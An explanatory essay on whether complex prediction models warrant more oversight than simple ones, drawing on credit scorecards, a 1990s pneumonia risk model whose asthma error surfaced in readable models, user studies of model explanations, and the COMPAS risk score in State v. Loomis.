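# Whether more complex AI models need more oversight than simpler ones

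## What makes a model complex and what oversight consists of

Banks, hospitals, courts and government agencies use statistical models to predict things such as whether a borrower will repay or a patient will deteriorate. Many of these institutions, and their regulators, supervise complex models more closely than simple ones, usually because people cannot see how the complex ones reach their answers. Oversight covers everything people do to check and correct a model, from testing it before use to switching it off. It is not obvious that complexity is a good guide to how much oversight a model needs, because a short formula can govern millions of loans and an enormous network may only sort holiday photographs.

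A ten-line credit scorecard is near the simple end of the range. In *FasterRisk*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022) used loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO to produce the one below, with an algorithm that searches for short point systems. The user adds up the points for every line that fits the applicant, and a higher total means a higher risk of default.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
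| External risk estimate up to 63 | +1 |
| External risk estimate up to 70 | +2 |
| External risk estimate up to 79 | +2 |
| Accounts on file for 59 months or less on average | +2 |
| 13 or fewer satisfactory accounts | +2 |
| 95% or fewer of accounts never delinquent | +1 |
| 46% or fewer of accounts are instalment loans | −1 |
| Date of last credit inquiry missing | −5 |
| Last credit inquiry 0 months ago, or date missing | +2 |
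| 37% or less of revolving credit in use | −2 |

The large neural networks behind chatbots are at the other end. The leading ones have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters, the adjustable numbers set during training, according to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026). Reading 100 billion parameters at one per second would take more than 3,000 years and teach the reader very little.

### From scorecards to neural networks

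Linear regression multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which suits quantities such as house prices. Logistic regression takes the same kind of sum and converts it into a probability between 0 and 1. It is the traditional method for credit scorecards. For the card above, with S as the total score, the conversion is:

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.327 × (S − 3)))

The constants 0.327 and 3 follow from the risk table that Liu and colleagues print under the card. For example, an applicant might have an external risk estimate of 68, an average of 80 months on file, 20 satisfactory accounts, 90% of accounts never delinquent, 30% instalment loans, a credit inquiry three months ago and half of her revolving credit in use. She scores 2 + 2 + 1 − 1 = 4 points, and the formula gives a 58% risk of default. If she used only 30% of her revolving credit, she would have 2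 points and a risk of 42%.

Each point multiplies the odds of default by about 1.39. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so they do not change in proportion to the probability. In an example from *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026), a rise in risk from 10% to 20% multiplies the odds by 2.25. Scorecard builders usually set their scale by choosing how many points double the odds, as Szepannek (2020) explains in *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages for Credit Scoring*. On this card, a little over two points double the odds.

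A card like this is easy to challenge because a reviewer can quickly spot a questionable line. If the date of the applicant's last inquiry were missing, she would gain 2 points and lose 5, and her estimated risk would drop from 58% to 34%. There may be a good reason for that in the data, but Szepannek mentions that regulators may forbid a score from improving when an applicant withholds information.

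A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A generalized additive model adds up a separate curve for each input, so a reader can plot each input's effect. The scorecard is a crude version of this, with steps in place of a curve. Its three lines on the external risk estimate together give five points for estimates up to 63, four up to 70, two up to 79 and none above. Some later additive models also include terms for selected pairs of inputs, as *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) describes.

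Gradient boosting adds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. One tree is easy to read, but hundreds added together are hard to follow because the effect of a single input is spread over all of them. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error. A single weight seldom corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

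### Why the number of parameters misleads

Model complexity is the number of independent quantities and interactions a person would need to describe how a model turns inputs into outputs. The number of parameters is an obvious but poor measure of it. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) gives the extreme example of a model whose prediction is just the sum of its parameters. Such a model could have a thousand parameters and still behave as if it had one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives the more realistic example of a polynomial with many terms, fitted with a penalty that is larger for higher powers. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line and the extra terms stay at zero.

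Effective dimensionality is an attempt to count only the parameters that matter. After training, a researcher can change the parameters slightly in some direction and measure the error. The error rises sharply in directions where the data have tightly constrained the parameters, and hardly changes in others. If λ is the curvature of the error in one direction and z is a fixed constant, that direction contributes λ / (λ + z) to the total. With z = 1 and four directions of curvature 100, 10, 0.01 and 0.001, the sum is about 1.9, so the model uses roughly two of its four parameters.

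Maddox and colleagues tried this on a small network with 2,181 parameters, which they trained to classify 1,000 points from a spiral-shaped dataset. The error stayed flat along the 2,000 least determined directions. They then moved the parameters a long way along the 500 flattest directions, and every point kept its label. A move about a hundredth of that size along the three steepest directions changed the classifier substantially. In larger image networks, once a network fitted its training data almost perfectly, making it wider lowered its effective dimensionality, so a bigger network can be simpler by this measure.

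The measure depends on how the model's equations are written, so Maddox and colleagues compare only models written in the same way. Its main use is to predict how well a network will do on new data. A low value does not mean the network is easy to interpret, because the directions that count are mixtures of many weights and have no names.

Counting interactions comes closer to what a human reader cares about. Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on the other, as when a high card balance signals more risk in an applicant with a short credit history. *Functional Decomposition and Shapley Interactions for Interpreting Survival Models* (2026) explains that almost any model's output can be split into a constant, the separate effects of single inputs, and the interactions of two or more. The number of possible pieces doubles with every added input. The scorecard has seven distinct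 inputs and so 128 possible pieces, of which 120 are interactions, all zero when the output is measured in points. Twenty inputs would allow more than a million pieces, although *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) notes that interactions usually weaken quickly as more inputs take part. The count is of little practical use for a language model, because the meaning of each word depends on so many others.

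Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is much easier to count, and the EU's AI Act uses it to set a legal threshold. But it doesn't directly measure the structure of the trained model.

No agreed measure of complexity covers all types of model. Allerbo and Schön (2026) propose one in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*. They also distinguish a model's complexity from that of the function it learns. A model's complexity limits how complex a function it can learn, but a complex model can still produce a simple function, as it does when all its parameters are zero. A regulator who puts every neural network in the top tier is therefore classifying each model by what it could have learned, which may be far more than it did learn.

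### Secrecy, complexity and three ways to be readable

People call a model a "black box" either because it is too complicated for a person to understand or because it is proprietary, and *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) uses the term for both. A model can be one without the other. A company can keep a ten-line scorecard secret, while a large network can be hard to understand even when anyone can download its parameters. A court order to disclose the model would let people fully understand the scorecard but would do little to help them understand the network.

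Researchers disagree about how much of the opacity is technical. *Brokerage in the Black Box* treats opacity as intrinsic to the mathematics of large models. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, think that technical opacity is often overstated, and they focus on opacity that organisations choose. Organisations justify it by citing trade secrets or the fear that applicants will "game" a system they understand. Cofone and Strandburg reply that these justifications can also hide bias or poor work. They also argue that an organisation can disclose error rates, key design choices and the characteristics of the training data even when nobody can follow how the model works.

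The two positions can be reconciled, since one concerns the mechanism inside the model and the other concerns facts about the model. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) observes that disclosing source code often adds little to an explanation, though the authorities will want it after a serious accident.

Readability also has several senses, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) separates three. In the first and strictest, a person can run the whole model by hand in reasonable time. In the second, a person can understand every input, parameter and calculation. In the third and loosest, a person understands the training procedure well enough to know, for instance, that it will always arrive at the same solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classifies decision trees as readable in the first sense, logistic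 regression and additive models in the second, and nearest-neighbour prediction, which relies on the most similar past cases, only in the third.

Those labels hold only for models of moderate size. Lipton points out that a very deep decision tree or a linear model with a huge number of inputs can be harder to read than a compact neural network. A model's parts can also mislead even when each is easy to understand. For example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age and infancy.

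*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) presents the three senses as nested, so a model that a person can run by hand also meets the two looser standards. The scorecard doesn't quite fit this scheme. Anyone can run it, but its most heavily weighted input appears from its name to be an estimate from somebody else's model, and Lipton's standard for understandable parts requires inputs that people can interpret. Lipton adds that human judgement is not transparent in any of the three senses.

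Developers who keep an opaque model can use a separate method to explain its outputs afterward, which is called a post-hoc explanation. Billa and colleagues warn that such explanations are approximations and may not match what the model did. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that institutions should use readable models from the start. That position depends partly on whether readable models are less accurate, which is disputed.

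### What oversight consists of

Oversight is a bundle of activities, and each finds different faults.

| Activity | What it can detect |
|---|---|
| Testing before use, on records that developers held back from training | Poor predictions, or a model that has memorised its training data |
| Validation, in which people other than the developers test whether the model works for its intended use | Mistakes the developers overlooked, such as an input that will not exist at the moment of decision |
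| Documentation of data, purpose and known limits | Use of the model for a job nobody tested it on |
| Monitoring of inputs, outputs and outcomes after launch | Changing conditions, declining accuracy, error rates that differ between groups |
| Human review of individual decisions | Outputs that clash with facts the model never received |
| Power to suspend or withdraw the model | Nothing by itself; it limits the damage once someone has found a fault |

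Much of this work doesn't require looking inside the model, since testers need only its predictions and the true outcomes. Lipton argues that people still want to look inside because test scores leave out things they care about. For example, a hiring model should improve productivity and also be ethical and legal, but developers usually cannot include ethics or legality in the quantity that training optimises.

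The most common test score for models that rank people by risk is the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case, such as a defaulter, above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose that two borrowers who later default had scores of 6 and 2, and three who repay had scores of 4, 1 and 0. The defaulter has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

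AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted probability would not change it. It therefore does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and the rates at which events occur. Of 100 applicants with a score of 2 on the card above, about 42 should default. If only 20 do, the card may still rank people well, but a lender who sets interest rates by its probabilities will overcharge these applicants.

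Both scores can decline after launch because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Lenders often look for this shift in the model's inputs. Szepannek demonstrates such a check on German loan data by comparing loan purposes in two samples. The share for business and new cars rose from 32.1% to 35.5%, while the share for used cars fell from 10.9% to 8.9%. The software combined the changes across all purposes into an index of 0.008 and labelled it insignificant. Lenders can run this kind of check before any of the new loans has had time to default, but it cannot reveal a change in how borrowers with the same characteristics behave.

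*Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026) illustrates how shift can affect models, using intensive-care records from 2008 to 2019. A neural network that predicted deaths had an AUC of 0.954 in training and 0.760 on later patients. A logistic regression with a few inputs chosen by experts stayed between 0.716 and 0.739. Lukas favors the simple model because it was more stable, but the network's worst result, 0.740, was marginally better than the regression's best. Part of the network's drop may also be the ordinary difference between a model's performance on records it has learned from and on records it has never seen.

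### Three claims inside one practice

The case for watching complex models more closely combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

One argument for more oversight is that complex models are harder to inspect. Testing this claim requires knowing what kind of readability an inspector needs, and whether a model is hard to inspect because it is complex or because its owner refuses to share it.

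Another argument for more oversight is that complex models fail more often, or in stranger ways. A fair test compares a complex model with a simpler one doing the same job under the same conditions. The intensive-care example shows that the result can depend heavily on whether "failing" means a larger drop in accuracy or a lower final accuracy. The kind of failure also matters, apart from how often it happens. Lipton notes that if a model makes mistakes on cases that people get right, there may always be an advantage in keeping human supervision.

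The last claim is that complex models can do more harm. Bank supervisors call how much depends on a model's output its materiality, and even a ten-line scorecard would have high materiality if it decided every mortgage application in a country. Evidence for this claim therefore has to separate the effect of complexity from the effects of how people use the model and how freely it can act without them.

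## A pneumonia risk model and the error only a readable version revealed

A medical project from the mid-1990s is a good test of the claim that complex models are harder to inspect. Pneumonia affected more than 3 million people a year in the United States at the time and led to over 900,000 hospital admissions in 1987. Many of these patients could have recovered at home on antibiotics, which is cheaper than a hospital stay and, for low-risk patients, safer. The project's researchers wanted a model to estimate each arriving patient's risk of death, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and send the others home.

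### What the neural network gained

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 hospitals. Clinical experts chose 46 inputs, including age, temperature, blood tests, chest X-ray findings and other illnesses. The researchers trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. About 11% of the patients had died.

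The main measure was based on the decision that doctors faced. The researchers took the patients each model rated safest, such as the safest 30%, and measured the model's error rate as the share who had died. For the safest 30%, that share was below 1.5% for every model. Across the range examined, from the safest 10% to the safest 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

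The models differed much more in size than in error. One logistic regression needed only nine inputs and ten parameters, and the researchers had begun converting it into a paper form. The neural network used all 46 inputs and about 600 weights. The differences in error were so small that, on average, the researchers would have needed about 450,000 test patients to show that another model's error differed from that of their standard logistic regression.

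This study did not report AUCs. The figures people usually quote, 0.86 for the neural network and 0.77 for logistic regression, come from *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). They match a different experiment on 2,287 other patients, described in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005). The models in that experiment predicted severe complications and some admissions to intensive care as well as death.

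The gap of 0.09 probably overstates what the complexity gained. With 1,601 training patients, the network had an AUC of 0.863 and logistic regression had 0.774. But with only 800, the network had 0.862 and logistic regression had 0.829. A model shouldn't normally get worse with more data, and the researchers suspected that their method of selecting its inputs was the cause. A list of 35 if-then rules, which a doctor could read in a few minutes, scored 0.851. That was not significantly different, statistically, from the score of the network, which was an average of ten networks with 15,104 weights each. Caruana and colleagues put the network's advantage over logistic regression at about 0.02 on the 14,199 patients of the 1997 study.

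Small gains can be worth a lot when a disease is this common. In the 2005 study, doctors had treated 280 of the 686 test patients at home, and five of them had a severe outcome. Following the network's predictions would have sent 394 patients home, also with five severe outcomes, and the researchers estimated this could save about $1.5 billion a year nationally. However, 132 of those 394 patients had been treated in hospital, and the estimate assumes they would have done just as well at home.

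### How asthma came to look protective

One of the eight methods produced if-then rules, and on one of the pneumonia datasets it learned that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthma actually makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana and colleagues explain that doctors knew this, so they usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The care worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia, and the models learned to associate asthma with the low death rate in the records.

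A hypothetical example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die at home, that intensive care reduces this to 5%, and that 11% of other patients die in hospital. The records contain only the 5% and 11% rates, so a model that fits them well will rate the asthmatics as safer. If doctors relied on this rating and sent asthmatics home, the asthmatics' death rate would rise from 5% to 20%.

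The 1997 study explicitly assumed that patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, and that assumption failed here. The researchers knew it was a weakness because all their data came from hospital patients. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would have been the ideal remedy, but it would have been unethical because some severely ill people would have been sent home.

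Ordinary testing could not reveal the problem because the test patients had received the same care as the patients in the training data, so a model that treated asthma as protective would score better on them than one that treated it as dangerous. Caruana (2017) said in a talk that even a model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95 would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it.

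The team reasoned that if the rule learner had learned the asthma pattern, the neural network must have learned it too. They could have fixed this, for instance by removing the asthma input or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried that the network might have learned similar patterns that nobody had thought of. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received more aggressive treatment, the network might rate pregnancy as protective. The team therefore rejected the network and used logistic regression.

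The logistic regression had learned the same error. It gave asthma a negative weight, which lowered the predicted risk, but the team could see this weight and change it to zero or to a positive number. Choosing a readable model let people with enough medical knowledge recognise the error, but did not prevent it.

This account dates from about twenty years after the event, and the 1997 paper doesn't mention the asthma rule. It does call the "black-box nature" of neural networks a weakness, because people could not easily see what a network had learned or add medical knowledge to it. Caruana co-wrote both papers.

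The team learned about the neural network's likely error by reading a different model. An institution that wants to use an opaque model could do the same deliberately, by training a readable one on the same data and looking for strange patterns. This would catch faults in the data that both models pick up, but it would miss any pattern that only the complex model can represent, which is why the team rejected the network.

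### Fitting and editing an additive model

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a newer method, a generalized additive model with pairwise terms. If p is the probability of death, the model is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of death, β₀ is a baseline, and each fⱼ is the curve for one input. Each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of inputs, such as age and cancer, and a reader can view it as a heat map.

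The curves come from gradient boosting, restricted so that each shallow decision tree uses only one input. The algorithm fits a tree for one input, adds a little of the result to that input's curve, and moves on to the next, cycling through all the inputs many times. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), an introduction to current software of this type, explains that taking turns helps when inputs are correlated. Because of the restriction, all the trees for age add up to one age curve, which ordinary gradient boosting does not provide.

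Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 random resamples of the patients and averaged the curves. Averaging makes the curves more stable, as *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) explains, and the spread between the resamples provides error bars. The algorithm then ranked all 1,035 pairs of inputs by how well they explained the remaining errors. Based on tests on held-back data, they kept ten pairs, giving a model with 46 curves and ten heat maps.

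The researchers shifted every curve so that it averaged zero. A patient's score therefore starts at the baseline of about −2.2, or a 10% risk of death, and each curve moves it up or down. An age of 86 adds about 0.35 and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the other curves added nothing, the total would be −0.85, or a 30% risk.

The table gives the AUCs for pneumonia and for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. A random forest averages many decision trees, and LogitBoost is a form of boosting.

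| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Hospital readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable model with pairs was the most accurate on pneumonia and practically tied for first on readmission. It also matched the best of the 1990s neural networks on the pneumonia data, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an abstract from a 2017 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Much of its advantage over logistic regression came from finer curves. The logistic regression used age bands and similar ranges drawn up by medical experts, and when Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same ranges, its AUC dropped by about 0.01.

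Like the old models, the new one learned that asthma was protective. Its asthma "curve" has only two values, one for patients with asthma and one for those without. Doctors can delete the curve, which sets its contribution to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without retraining the model or changing the other curves. Retraining without the asthma input could be worse, because related inputs such as wheezing might take over part of its effect. If doctors redraw the curve, they have to decide how much asthma should raise the risk, since records of hospital patients don't show what would have happened to them at home.

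Engineers use the same kind of editing today. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) describes how engineers adjusted the curves of a model that predicts how far ground slides sideways in an earthquake. They changed only the curves for inputs whose physical effects they understood.

The curves showed other suspicious patterns in the pneumonia model. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. The 1990s team had not recognised either pattern, even though it had readable models. The heart-rate curve was odd because the database recorded both normal and missing values as zero. It therefore contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, and 91% of patients had a value of zero.

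Even a readable curve can be hard to judge. The risk jumped at age 67 and again at 86. The first jump might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance, and the second might reflect how doctors treat very old patients, but either could be an accident of the data. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations, not causes. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) similarly cautions that expert knowledge may not justify the explanations given by today's versions of the model.

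A model's size also affects how easily it can be checked. The readmission model had 3,956 inputs and 4,456 terms, so a reviewer who spent one minute on each term would need 74 hours. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six most important terms for each of three patients, which helps a doctor understand a prediction but could easily leave an error like the asthma one undiscovered. A reviewer can partly test an opaque model with 46 inputs by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" and seeing how the prediction changes. A small opaque model may therefore be easier to check for this kind of error than a very large readable one, although the reviewer still has to think of the right tests.

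### When users can see the workings

The pneumonia researchers were looking for faults in a model before anyone relied on it. Most users instead make a decision about one case with the model's help. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a readable model helps these users notice its mistakes, using four experiments in which 3,800 members of the public estimated the prices of New York apartments.

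The models were linear regressions with either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the prediction. Everyone saw the same information about the apartments, and the researchers chose apartments for which the two models almost always gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference between the groups therefore came from the model's presentation.

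In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then estimated the prices of twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments tested whether people would follow the model when it was wrong. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

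People who saw the two-input model's weights were best at guessing its predictions. But they did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have improved their estimates. On the invented apartment, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who could not. The result was less clear for a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, where people who had no model made the best estimates.

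A second experiment, with prices closer to the national average, gave similar results. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of visible weights disappeared. The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment. They tested this in a fourth experiment with 800 people, some of whom saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made people worse at correcting the model when there was no warning. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

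These results don't contradict the pneumonia case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had used the visible weights to find the model's weak point, since the large weight on bathrooms showed which apartments it would misprice. They add that this would have been harder with an opaque model. Being able to read the model helped people search for its faults, even though it hindered people who were estimating prices.

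*Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a 2020 article, argues that explanations mostly help doctors with systematic errors, which follow a pattern, and much less with random ones. The asthma and bathroom errors were both systematic, yet participants often failed to correct the bathroom error. Although systematic errors may be easier to find, someone still has to look for them.

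### Newer experiments and expert users

In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) gave people a better chance to find a readable model's faults. They deliberately trained an additive model of bicycle rentals on too little data, which produced implausible curves, such as one showing higher demand in strong wind. They told 42 participants that the model was imperfect, showed them the curves and let them practise on 16 cases with feedback.

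The participants' predictions were better than the model's, with an average error of 99 rentals compared with 121. However, when asked to pick the region where a curve was most wrong, they were right only about 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A chatbot that answered questions about the model helped no more than a written guide. The study had no group with an opaque model, so the participants may have improved because of the feedback or common sense about cycling.

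Most other recent studies look at explanations of opaque systems, and many find that explanations make people trust a system more whether or not it is right. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with over 1,500 people in which explanations made them more likely to accept a model's decisions, including wrong ones. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that the more convincing a language model's explanations were, the worse people became at spotting its wrong answers. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on recognising architectural styles, in which incorrect explanations hurt people's performance even after they stopped working with the AI.

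There is some evidence, however, that explanations can help. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), some participants said that explanations helped them find errors in the AI's logic, although participants overall reported using explanations less often when the AI was wrong (48% of the time) than when it was right (56%). *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that explanations reliably improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive, but were of little use for judging whether a review was positive or negative. This is probably because people can already judge a review's tone by reading it but are poor at detecting deception.

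Most of these participants were not experts, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues acknowledge that data scientists or specialists might behave differently. A doctor knows that asthma is dangerous, while a member of the public may have no firm opinion about the price of a third bathroom. But studies of doctors give only modest support to the idea that expertise makes a difference.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the figures may not carry over to a real product. The experiment also examined trust in advice and did not test whether seeing a model's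 workings would have helped.

Two other studies did test how explanations affect doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own and 87.7% with an AI's predictions. When the software also highlighted the parts of the image that had influenced its prediction, accuracy was 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors*, published in 2024, examined 359 cases in which the physician had been wrong and the AI right. The physicians still made the wrong diagnosis in 170 cases when they saw only the AI's answer, and in 160 when they also saw an explanation. This small benefit came from accepting correct advice, not from catching bad advice.

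The pneumonia team had people with medical knowledge examine the whole model before using it on patients, and neither of these studies repeats that step. The experiments are therefore weak evidence against using readable models to help with validation, and Rudin's case for using them in high-stakes decisions can rest on that benefit. They do count against relying on a doctor or loan officer to catch a model's mistakes case by case just because they can see how it works. Simple warnings may help more with individual cases. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a 2026 study using simulated medical diagnoses, found that warnings about AI mistakes made participants less likely to adopt a biased system's errors. A hospital can give such warnings about an opaque model as easily as about a readable one.

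## Reoffending scores in American courts

Defendants in many American courts receive a risk score without being able to see how it is calculated. Unlike the pneumonia researchers, who rejected a neural network because nobody could understand it, defendants have no power to reject the score. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) estimates the risk that a person will commit another crime. It had assessed more than a million offenders since 1998, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). Its developer, Northpointe (now equivant), treats the formula as a trade secret.

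### What outsiders know about COMPAS

Corrections staff use COMPAS to plan supervision and treatment, and some judges see the results before sentencing. Each person gets three risk scores from 1 to 10, for misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Scores up to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 or more as high, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*. The scores are deciles, so an 8 puts someone in the eighth tenth of a comparison group ranked from lowest risk to highest, and does not mean an 80% chance of reoffending.

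The full questionnaire has 137 questions, including one about how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. But equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* states that the risk score uses only six inputs and that most of the other questions concern the defendant's needs. Outsiders cannot confirm this. *Psychological AI* notes that they do not even know whether the formula is a weighted sum or nonlinear.

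*The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* describes an attempt to reconstruct part of the formula from records in Broward County, Florida. The results suggested that the score depends nonlinearly on age, which contradicts the company's stated method. The secrecy also makes the score harder for critics to analyse. The news organisation ProPublica reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score, after adjusting for age, sex, and earlier and later crimes. That calculation assumed a linear effect of age, so it may be wrong if the reconstruction is correct.

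### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him high-risk on all three scales, along with a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment. He imposed sentences totalling eleven years, six of them in prison.

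Loomis argued that the secrecy of the formula violated his right to be sentenced on accurate information. The state's supreme court disagreed. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers attached to it, such as the entry for 12 previous arrests. He could also use other evidence to argue that the scores were wrong.

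This reasoning covers mistakes in the inputs but not in the formula. If COMPAS gave arrests too much weight, Loomis could confirm that he had been arrested 12 times and still be unable to find the error. The justices themselves could not tell how COMPAS used gender. Loomis's lawyers said that it treated gender as a cause of crime, while the state said that it only compared each offender with others of the same gender. The justices approved the use of gender anyway, because they thought it made the scores more accurate.

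The court did limit how judges may use the scores. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every pre-sentence report that contains COMPAS scores must warn the judge that the method is secret, that it relies on group data, that its racial fairness is in doubt, that no study has validated it for Wisconsin, and that its developers did not design it for sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, partly because the trial judge said he would have imposed the same one without the scores.

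Wisconsin chose COMPAS as its statewide tool in 2012, but four years later nobody had finished validating it on the state's own population. The formula's secrecy didn't prevent this, because validation requires only the scores and a record of who reoffended. Bradley cited studies from other states with mixed results. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study found that the general scale reached the conventional standard of 0.70, but the violence scale did not.

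Justice Shirley Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's poor understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and received few answers. She also called the court's refusal to accept a brief from Northpointe a mistake.

### Two inputs against COMPAS

Abrahamson's opinion cited a 2014 study in which a model with four inputs (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) performed as well as COMPAS. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) matched COMPAS with a model that used two inputs.

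Researchers used records of 7,214 defendants in Broward County from 2013 and 2014. A little under half of them reoffended within two years, so a rule predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right slightly more than half the time. The researchers randomly chose 1,000 defendants and paid people online to predict which ones would reoffend. Each participant read 50 short descriptions of defendants, covering age, sex, current charge and criminal record, and learned after each prediction whether it was correct. Twenty people judged each defendant.

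| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| One participant, on average | 62% |
| Majority vote of 20 participants | 67.0% |
| COMPAS | 65.4% |
| Logistic regression with seven inputs | 66.6% |
| Logistic regression with age and number of previous convictions | Almost the same as COMPAS |

In Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), Farid said the two-input model reflects something "kind of obvious", that young people with many previous convictions are high-risk. More complicated algorithms never beat the two-input model. The article also described a list of rules about age, sex and previous convictions from Cynthia Rudin's team, published by Angelino and colleagues. The list would fit on a business card and predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS.

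COMPAS's developer, equivant, objected that the tool has six inputs, not 137. The company also suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested the two-input model on the data used to build it, which would exaggerate its accuracy. It took the similar results as confirmation that COMPAS predicts well.

The first objection matters for the history of COMPAS, but it strengthens the case that the task needs little complexity, since COMPAS would be a small model too. The second objection is weaker. In *Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?*, Bansak (2018) trained a seven-input logistic regression on the same records, tested it on 1,000 defendants left out of training, and repeated this 1,000 times. Its accuracy was usually between 65% and 70%. A model with only two inputs is even less able to memorise its training data.

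Bansak also tried gradient boosting, which did only slightly better than logistic regression. Its AUC was usually between 0.71 and 0.76, compared with 0.69 to 0.75, and its probabilities were slightly better calibrated.

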